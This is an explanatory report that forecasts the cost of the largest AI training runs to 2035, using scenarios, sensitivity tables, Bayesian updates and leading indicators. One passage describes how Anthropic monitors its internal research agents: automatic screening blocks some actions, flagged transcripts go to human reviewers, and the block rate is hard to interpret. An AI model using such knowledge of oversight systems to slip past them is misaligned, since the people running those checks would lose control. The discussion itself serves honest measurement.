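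Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* extends that work to 2031. It projects that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 gigawatts, while yearly growth falls from 2.2× to 1.25×. Growth is limited by the supply of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. About 700 machines should exist by 2031, and using half their capacity for AI would allow 390 to 430 gigawatts. Growth of 1.25× in power still means growth of about 1.75× in computing if energy efficiency keeps improving 1.4× a year. But 370 gigawatts is about three times the average power that the IEA expects all data centres to draw in 2030, so the projection can be right only if the IEA's forecast is far too low.

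### The projections that have met their dates

Some of Dean's figures are now old enough to check.

| Quantity | Forecast in April 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI computing power, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million |
| Leading developer's compute bill, 2026 | $40 billion | About $50 billion |
| Largest final run, by February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | About 5 × 10^26 |

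Estimates of the first outcome have risen. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and later estimates for the end of 2025 are higher.

Dean's forecast was nearly right about the chips and somewhat low on the money, but about eight times too high on the largest training run. Even if the leading models used 10^27 FLOP, as David Sacks estimated, it was four times too high. Dean assumed that the leading developer would use 9 per cent of the world's computing power, which was close to OpenAI's actual share. The mistake was assuming that 40 per cent of that would go to training runs. Denain and Wu found that OpenAI's final runs took less than 10 per cent of its R&D compute spending in 2024.

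In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reached a similar verdict on their own scenario. They found that compute had grown mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run. Across all their quantitative measures, progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as they had predicted, a figure they raised to 75 per cent in July 2026. Dean's forecast that the leading developer will use 10 gigawatts by December 2027 is still unresolved, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts that year.

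Belfield's ranges are wide enough to have held so far. Grok 4, trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fits the row for 2025. The cluster in the next row came early. A one-gigawatt site was already running in November 2026, but Belfield doesn't expect the training run paired with that cluster until 2028.

### How earlier forecasts went wrong

In 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that growth in training compute could not continue for long and might already be slowing. It cited the expense of training, the scarcity of AI chips, and the congestion between processors that very large models caused. By CSET's figures, a model from 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a famous one from 2012, or growth of 5.3× a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. All three obstacles were real, but developers overcame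 them by spending more. CSET was more accurate in expecting better algorithms to matter more.

Another forecast, from 2024, gave a 33 per cent chance that growth in the number of chips per training run would slow sharply right after GPT-5. A run ten times larger would need 1 to 2.5 gigawatts, and no data centre of that size existed then. Critics replied that developers could spread a run over several sites. Developers have since built gigawatt sites, so power did not stop them. Yet the largest run in Epoch AI's published figures dates from 2025, so growth in the size of final runs may have slowed anyway, perhaps because developers found better uses for their chips.

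Forecasts of what AI could do have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

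Todd's explanation of his errors is useful for cost forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old and new trends, but the faster trend continued. He also misread growth on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test is as large as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

Other assessments have found forecasters more accurate. Epoch AI found that the median prediction for the top AI score on a very hard mathematics test at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. In the same survey, the median prediction was 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and, as Lifland and Kokotajlo note, 7 points too high on a programming test. Respondents also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

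Forecasts of AI revenue and capability have tended to be too low, while forecasts of the largest training run have been too high. Epoch AI's projected count of models above 10^26 FLOP also looks too high. Raising every forecast on the grounds that people underestimate AI would have made the training-run and model-count forecasts worse.

### Four illustrative scenarios

All four scenarios start from the central estimate for 2026, in which the largest training run uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP and costs $500 million. Price-performance improves 1.49× a year throughout. The fixed capability is a task that costs $100 to run at the end of 2026. Its price falls more slowly after 2030 in every scenario, because Roodman and Bye found that price declines slow as a capability ages. The growth rates are assumptions.

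| Scenario | Yearly growth in the largest run's cost | Yearly fall in the task's price | Leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 2.4× to 2031, then 1.2× | 4× to 2030, then 2× | 5 in 2030, 4 in 2035 |
| Stall | None | 3× to 2030, then 1.7× | 4 in 2030, 3 in 2035 |
| Efficiency | 1.5× to 2030, then 1.2× | 6× to 2030, then 2.5× | 6 in 2030, 8 in 2035 |
| Limits | 1.7× to 2029, then a cap on compute | 4× to 2030, then 1.7× | 5 in both years |

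In the growth scenario, investors keep paying for larger runs until supply limits slow the growth in run size after 2031. The largest run costs $500 million × 2.4^4, or about $17 billion, in 2030 and $83 billion in 2035. A developer with the $125 billion research budget projected earlier would have to spend 30 per cent of it on final runs to afford two of these in 2030. That is three times OpenAI's share in 2024. If research budgets grow 1.5× in 2031 and 1.25× a year after that, the same share pays for nearly two runs in 2035. The largest run in 2035 would use 1.8 × 10^30 FLOP, more than half the lowest estimate of the latency ceiling.

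**Stall.** The budget for the largest run stops growing now, which is an earlier and more complete slowdown than Nesov expects. The run's compute grows only as fast as price-performance, rising 36-fold over nine years to about 10^28 FLOP, and the run still costs $500 million. Contracts for 2027 would keep developers' total compute bills rising for a while, but that is compatible with a flat budget for the largest run. Each remaining developer trains two base models a year, since waiting six months would let the same budget buy only 22 per cent more compute.

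A complete stall is more pessimistic than ordinary commercial forecasts. S&P Global (2026) projects that infrastructure revenue from training and fine-tuning will grow 21 per cent a year, from $127 billion in 2025 to $336 billion in 2030. If the stall came at the end of 2028, after two more years of 2.4× growth, the cost of the largest training run would level off at $2.9 billion.

In the efficiency scenario, better algorithms let developers compete without record-breaking runs, as Anthropic did in 2026. Epoch AI gives two more reasons for restraint. When returns are uncertain, investors prefer to fund one step and see what it earns before deciding on the next, and each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the wait between starting a project and selling the result. The largest run costs $2.5 billion in 2030 and $6.3 billion in 2035. In 2030, a tenth of a $125 billion research budget would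 pay for five runs of that size. Each would take 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which Meta's planned Hyperion site could finish in about two months. Cheaper runs also allow more companies to stay at the frontier.

**Limits.** Costs grow 1.7× a year until the end of 2029, when governments cap the compute of any one run at the size of the largest so far, about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. As chips improve, the cost of a run that size falls from $2.5 billion in 2029 to $1.6 billion in 2030 and $220 million in 2035. Each developer trains one base model a year. If the cap ended in 2035, a developer willing to spend what it spent in 2029 could immediately train with 11 times as much compute as the cap allowed. The cap could also last longer. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation and not a prediction, has the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

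| Scenario | Largest run, 2030 | Largest run, 2035 | The $100 task, 2030 | The $100 task, 2035 | New base models, 2030 | New base models, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | $17 billion | $83 billion | 39 cents | 1.2 cents | 10 | 8 |
| Stall | $500 million | $500 million | $1.23 | 9 cents | 8 | 6 |
| Efficiency | $2.5 billion | $6.3 billion | 8 cents | 0.08 cents | 30 | 40 |
| Limits | $1.6 billion | $220 million | 39 cents | 3 cents | 5 | 5 |

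The number of base models is a poor guide to cost. The Growth and Stall scenarios differ by only two models in each year, but the cost of their largest runs in 2035 differs 165-fold. A developer can release few base models because each run is enormous or because another run isn't worth paying for.

### Which input matters most

A forecaster can see where the uncertainty comes from by changing one input at a time. The table starts from the Efficiency path, which reaches $6.3 billion in 2035.

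| Input | Range | Cost of the largest run in 2035 | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in 2026 | $150 million to $2 billion | $1.9 billion to $25 billion | 13 |
| Yearly growth to 2030 | 1.2× to 2.4× | $2.6 billion to $41 billion | 16 |
| When growth slows | End of 2028 to end of 2033 | $4 billion to $12 billion | 3 |
| Yearly growth afterwards | 1.01× to 1.23× | $2.7 billion to $7.1 billion | 3 |

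If the inputs are independent, growth before the slowdown accounts for the largest share of the variance in the 2035 cost forecast, about 46 per cent on a logarithmic scale. The cost in 2026 accounts for another 40 per cent. Developers already know what they spent, and if they disclosed it in full today, that would narrow the forecast more than knowing exactly when growth will slow.

That ranking depends on how fast costs grow before the slowdown. At 1.5× a year, delaying the slowdown from 2028 to 2033 only triples the final cost. At 2.4× a year, the same delay multiplies the final cost by 32, which makes the date of the slowdown the most important input.

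### Why multiplying the ranges misleads

Setting all four inputs to their low values puts the cost of the largest training run in 2035 at about $230 million, and setting them all high puts it at $1.4 trillion. That 6,000-fold range is wider than an 80 per cent interval, even if each input's own range is an 80 per cent interval. If the inputs were independent, the chance of all four landing in their top tenth would be one in 10,000, and the combined 80 per cent range would be only about 60-fold.

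Real inputs aren't independent, however. For two of them, with a and b as the widths of their ranges in orders of magnitude:

combined width² = a² + b² + 2 × correlation × a × b

If two uncorrelated inputs could each be ten times higher or lower than their central values, their product could be 26 times higher or lower than its own. That factor rises to 70 if the inputs have a correlation of 0.7 and falls to 6 if the correlation is −0.7.

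Several of the inputs rise and fall together. High revenue attracts investment, which pays for chip factories and lets developers buy more compute. More compute speeds up algorithmic progress, and in Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving compute growth halves capability growth. A forecaster who treats compute and algorithms as independent will therefore make the range for effective compute too narrow. GATE avoids some of this problem because it models investment, compute and output in a single loop.

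Other inputs are negatively correlated. Money spent on a larger run can't fund a second one, so cost per run and number of runs can't both be at their highest. Combining the cost per run from the Growth scenario with the number of runs from the Efficiency scenario would give 40 runs at $83 billion each in 2035, or $3.3 trillion for final runs alone. Very fast progress also makes a government cap more likely, which would rule out some of the highest costs.

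The simplest remedy is to draw a scenario first, choosing Growth, Stall, Efficiency or Limits according to its probability, and then draw each input from a range that suits that scenario. The forecaster repeats this a few thousand times.

### Assigning and revising probabilities

The starting probabilities have to come from judgement. Limits gets 25 per cent, matching the one-in-four chance already given to a cap, although a cap lasting from 2029 to 2035 is less likely than a short one. Efficiency also gets 25 per cent, because the record run has grown little since 2025 while capability has kept improving. Growth gets 20 per cent, because it needs a return to the older trend and several more years of generous funding. Stall gets 15 per cent.

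The remaining 15 per cent is for futures that fit none of the four scenarios, such as an intelligence explosion that makes today's notions of cost or a base model meaningless. Some forecasters would give such futures a much higher probability. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They rely mainly on METR's estimate for Anthropic, which METR gave with a wide range.

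Across the four defined scenarios, the median cost of the largest run in 2035 is $6.3 billion, which is the figure for the Efficiency scenario. The mean is about $21 billion, but nine tenths of it comes from the Growth scenario, so a single "expected cost" would not describe any of the scenarios.

New evidence should change the probabilities by a fixed rule:

new probability = old probability × chance of the evidence in that scenario ÷ total of these products for all scenarios

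Suppose a developer announces by the end of 2028 that it has finished a training run costing at least $2.5 billion. The chances in the middle column are illustrative.

| Scenario | Probability before | Chance of such a run | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 20% | 60% | 49% |
| Stall | 15% | 2% | 1% |
| Efficiency | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Limits | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| None of these | 15% | 30% | 19% |

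The forecaster should fill in the middle column before the evidence arrives, because afterwards it is easy to decide that a surprise was likely all along.

The AI Futures Project revises its model in much the same way, by discarding simulated futures that don't match new data. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold, but even their most aggressive settings had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by then. The few simulated futures that matched were unusual, and their median date for superhuman AI researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When a model gives a very low probability to something that then happens, the model is probably wrong, and filtering its output can't fix that. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached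 no firm conclusion.

Frequent revision also shows how uncertain a forecast is. The improved model of December 2025 moved the project's dates for coding automation three to five years later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, after three months of unexpectedly fast progress. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added coding speed-ups and revenue as alternatives to time horizons, because nobody knew how long a time horizon would amount to full automation. There were good reasons for each change, but a range of only a year or two is too narrow if the median can move by years within months.

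AI systems can now help with part of this work. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best of them match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unsettled whether they do as well on conditional questions, such as "what will the largest run cost if governments impose a cap?" For now, they are safer to use for estimating the probability of a near-term event than for estimating the costs within each scenario.

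## Choosing indicators that would show a change of course

Scenario probabilities stay useful only if forecasters revise them. To decide when to do so, forecasters need indicators that change earlier and are easier to observe than the cost of the largest training run. Developers rarely disclose that cost, and by the time outsiders have estimated it, the investment decisions behind it are years old.

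### What makes an indicator useful

A good indicator changes before the outcome does. A gigawatt data centre takes 2.1 years to build, so a construction start in 2028 is evidence about the training runs of 2030 and later, whereas a count of new releases gives no advance warning.

A useful indicator has to be available regularly and measured the same way each time. According to Stanford HAI (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Company accounts and satellite images of building sites are more dependable because they don't require developers to be open about their research.

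A good indicator is hard for companies to inflate, even by accident. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When the company polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent said AI let them produce about four times as much. METR estimated that the models were improving only about twice as fast.

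In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) prefers revenue as an indicator because customers have to pay, which makes it hard to fake. He found that frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and an annualised 8× in the first part of 2026, and was trending towards Anthropic's 10×. But by October Anthropic's growth had slowed to a pace of 2.4× a year, which shows that a few months of revenue can still mislead.

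Finally, the signal has to be more likely in one scenario than in another:

strength of evidence = chance of the signal in one scenario ÷ chance in the other

If investment has a 50 per cent chance of falling in the Stall scenario and a 5 per cent chance in the Growth scenario, a fall multiplies the odds of Stall against Growth by ten. The number of new base models differs little between the two scenarios, so it would barely change those odds.

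### Ten indicators and proposed thresholds

The thresholds below are proposals, not published standards. The lead times are rough judgements, except for construction. "Rise" and "fall" refer to the indicator, which may move in the opposite direction to costs.

| Indicator | Late 2026 value | Source | Lead time | Rise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5× | Epoch AI | 6 months to 2 years | 3× over four quarters | 1.8× over four quarters |
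| Memory's share of chip component costs | 63% (late 2025) | Epoch AI | 1 to 2 years | 70% | 50% |
| Yearly growth of the largest data centre, including sites under construction | 2.2× to January 2028 | Calculated from Epoch AI | 2 years | 3.3× | 1.5× |
| Hyperscalers' capital expenditure ÷ operating cash flow | About 1 | Epoch AI | 1 to 3 years | 1.4 for two quarters | 0.8 for two quarters |
| Anthropic's compute cost ÷ revenue | 58% | Dina | 1 to 2 years | 80% for two quarters | 40% for two quarters |
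| Yearly gain in chip price-performance | 1.49× | Epoch AI | Up to 1 year | 1.8× over three years | 1.2× over three years |
| Yearly fall in the price of a two-year-old capability | 4.7× | Roodman and Bye | None | 6× | 3× |
| Interval between base models | 3 to 6 months at OpenAI | Inferred from its releases | None | 8 months | 2 months |
| Gap between finishing a model and releasing it | About 1 month for GPT-5.5 | Thompson | 1 to 6 months | 6 months | 2 weeks |
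| Lag of open-weight models | 4.8 to 6 months (mid-2026) | Cloutier and colleagues | 6 to 12 months | 12 months | 2 months |

The data centre figure comes from two sites. Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Hyperion should have 3.7 million fourteen months later, growth of 2.2× a year. The capacity of the largest site had been growing 3.3× a year since August 2024. Unless a larger site opens sooner, this growth has already slowed, though not enough to cross the proposed threshold.

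Other rows need a second number to interpret them. Memory's share of costs could fall because suppliers have opened new production lines or because buyers have stopped bidding, and chip sales would show which. A compute bill equal to 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue would point towards Stall if investors were reluctant to cover the difference, but towards Growth if they were eager to. A longer gap between finishing and releasing models could come from government review, a chip shortage, or a developer keeping its best model for its own research.

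If open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged only two months behind frontier models, a $17 billion training run would be very hard to justify, which would favour the Efficiency scenario. A lag of a year would make large runs more attractive.

### Telling a break from noise

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI capabilities had accelerated, using a method that works for most of the indicators above. Epoch fitted eight curves to each of four measures, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. The measures were the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests and an index built from WeirdML, a programming test.

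A flexible curve can always be made to fit the past, so the researchers judged each curve on data it hadn't seen:

1. Fit the curve to the early part of the record.
2. Predict the scores of the next six months and measure the error.
3. Add one more observation to the early part and repeat.
4. Prefer the curve with the lowest average error.

They also checked whether removing a single model, or a tenth of the days in the record, changed the winner. In one version of the data, they connected successive record scores with a line so that more frequent releases wouldn't by themselves look like faster progress.

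Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best predicted the three measures that accelerated. There was a jump between the lines, and the one for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study provides much stronger evidence of acceleration than of any particular growth rate. The three measures also focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. WeirdML, the one measure that showed no acceleration, had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

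The date of a break is less certain than its size. In an earlier analysis by Epoch AI, the ECI frontier rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The November 2026 dashboard compares 6 points a year for non-reasoning models with 14 since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. The pace roughly doubled in both analyses, but the dates of the change are five months apart, and the earlier one is before the release of the reasoning models that supposedly caused the change.

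The pace of improvement is less reliable when measured over a short window. In the scores published by Epoch AI, GPT-5 set a record of 150.0 on 7 August 2025, and by 17 November the record had risen only to 150.3. That pace of about 1 point a year would have looked like a stall. The next day Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, which raised the pace since August to 14 points a year, the same as the long-run trend. Even that figure is uncertain, because Gemini 3 Pro's confidence interval of 151.5 to 158.4 is consistent with anything from 5 to 30 points a year.

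Watching more indicators also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of ten independent indicators has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at every check, the chance of at least one is 40 per cent. The chance of two or more is only 9 per cent, so it makes sense to wait for a second signal before making a large revision, provided the two don't share a cause.

### How many releases it takes

OpenAI's top versions show how slowly evidence about release intervals builds up. The six gaps between December 2025 and November 2026 average 57 days, with a standard deviation (a measure of scatter) of 18 days. A common rule accepts a change in an average when it is at least twice its standard error:

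change in average gap ≥ 2 × 18 × √(1/6 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of gaps observed since the suspected change. The table assumes that the scatter stays at 18 days.

| New average gap | New gaps needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 3 | 3 months |
| 35 days | 5 | 6 months |
| 40 days | 18 | 2 years |
| 45 days | No number is enough | – |
| 85 days | 3 | 8 months |

A fall to 45 days could never pass the test, however many releases followed it, because six earlier gaps are too few to estimate the old average precisely enough. A longer record from before the change would help. These figures are minimums, since a stricter test for small samples would require slightly higher ones.

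Changes in the release rate of base models are even harder to detect. At three releases a year, the average gap is about four months. If the gaps vary just as much relative to their average, forecasters could confirm that the interval had halved after three new gaps, which would take six months. Confirming a 30 per cent reduction would take over four years, nearly half of the 2030s. Forecasters should therefore expect to detect only large changes in this indicator and look to budgets and chips for early warning.

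### Anthropic's proposed measures

In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) plans to watch in 2027 how much of the work of model development AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. Anthropic had proposed public measures of both, and of how compute is allocated, in September 2026.

The first measure grades research work on Epoch AI's scale, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the measure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grade.

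By August, Claude led 26 per cent of the measured work at Anthropic and led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent, but did none of it with full autonomy. The share it led had been under 1 per cent in February according to IT之家, or 1 per cent in March according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Todd's extrapolation that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. The index is too new to extrapolate reliably, and it does not directly measure how much faster research goes, since staff could hand over a quarter of their tasks and still wait just as long for experiments to finish.

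Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic oversight system screened every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review, and about 50 of those went to a person. A change in the blocking rate is hard to interpret, because a drop could mean better-behaved agents, a laxer filter or easier work.

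Compute allocation is the measure closest to a cost forecast. In one week of July, safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's AI research compute, or 12 per cent of the portion used by AI systems doing research themselves. These figures are low because the company counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. Regular reporting of how compute is split between final training runs, experiments and customers would be more useful for forecasting costs, since wrong assumptions about that split led Dean to overestimate the largest run about eightfold. Anthropic considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

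All these values come from the company itself. The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to admit could check whether the sampled week was typical, whether human graders agree with Claude's grades, and whether any definition changed between publications. If they worked at several companies, they could also make the figures comparable across them.

Outsiders may also interpret the same evidence differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact that review too, so outside verification doesn't guarantee that the public sees the reasons for a conclusion. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* says companies may have to share some measures only with auditors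 or governments, and recommends using several measures because none tracks automation perfectly. For now, the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* observes.

### False alarms

A false alarm caused by a single outlier is the easiest kind to catch. The forecaster removes that AI model from the data and fits the trend again, as Epoch AI did. If the apparent break disappears, it depended on that one model, and the forecaster should wait for another like it before concluding that the trend has changed.

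New names and launch habits, such as OpenAI's tiers or the move away from annual flagships that Segreto described, can suddenly change a release count. To avoid mistaking this for a change of course, forecasters can check whether the interval between base models changed too.

Scores from before and after a change to a benchmark aren't directly comparable, so a forecaster should score old models on the new version before concluding that progress has sped up. When METR (2026) revised its time-horizon tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised estimated yearly growth from 4.6× to 6.9×. The new estimate was still just inside the old one's confidence interval, which started at 129 days. METR moved to harder tasks again later in the year, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)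 puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

A developer that is catching up appears to be accelerating until its backlog runs out. gw's reading of OpenAI's pretraining loss is one example. nostalgebraist described a subtler one, a pair of ECI breaks in which OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once, at different times. Multiplying the two breaks would wrongly imply that the frontier was moving four times as fast as before. Fitting a separate trend to each developer exposes the mistake.

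Internal models can create a false alarm or hide a real change. Suppose a developer's public models gain 14 points a year and come out two months after it finishes them. If a chart dates these by release but ends with an internal model dated by completion, a year's gain appears to take ten months, and the pace looks like 17 points a year. Using completion dates throughout avoids this error. Leaving out internal models can also mislead. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos, and that the internal ones rule this out.

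### A full update

Suppose that in 2028 the hyperscalers' ratio of capital expenditure to operating cash flow is 0.78 one quarter and 0.75 the next. The ratio would then have been below the proposed threshold of 0.8 for two quarters.

The forecaster first checks whether something other than a slowdown in investment explains the fall in the ratio. If the ratio fell because AI revenue raised cash flow, that is good for investment and supports Growth. If companies leased data centres instead of building them, other firms are still doing the construction. Cheaper memory could reduce spending without reducing the number of chips bought, and buyers might be waiting for Nvidia's next generation. In this example, spending itself has fallen, leases have not replaced it, and chip orders for the following year are also down.

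Next come the chances of such a signal in each scenario, which are illustrative here.

| Scenario | Probability before | Chance of the signal by the end of 2028 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Stall | 15% | 50% | 40% |
| Efficiency | 25% | 20% | 27% |
| Limits | 25% | 15% | 20% |
| None of these | 15% | 10% | 8% |

For Stall, the earlier rule for revising probabilities gives 0.15 × 0.50 ÷ 0.1875, or 40 per cent.

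Across the four defined scenarios, the median cost of the largest run in 2035 drops from $6.3 billion to $500 million, and the mean from about $21 billion to about $7 billion. The median drops so far because it moves from the Efficiency scenario's figure to the Stall scenario's. By 2028, however, the starting cost of $500 million would be out of date. If the record run had reached $2.9 billion by then, the cost in the Stall scenario would level off there, and so would the median.

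Suppose growth in chip sales then drops below 1.8×. Treating this as independent evidence, with the same chances as before, would raise the probability of Stall from 40 to 68 per cent. But hyperscalers buy a large share of the chips, so a fall in their spending makes weak chip sales likely in every scenario. If the chance of weak sales, given that fall, is 95 per cent in Stall, 85 per cent in Efficiency and Limits, and 80 per cent in the other two rows, the probability of Stall rises only to 43 per cent.
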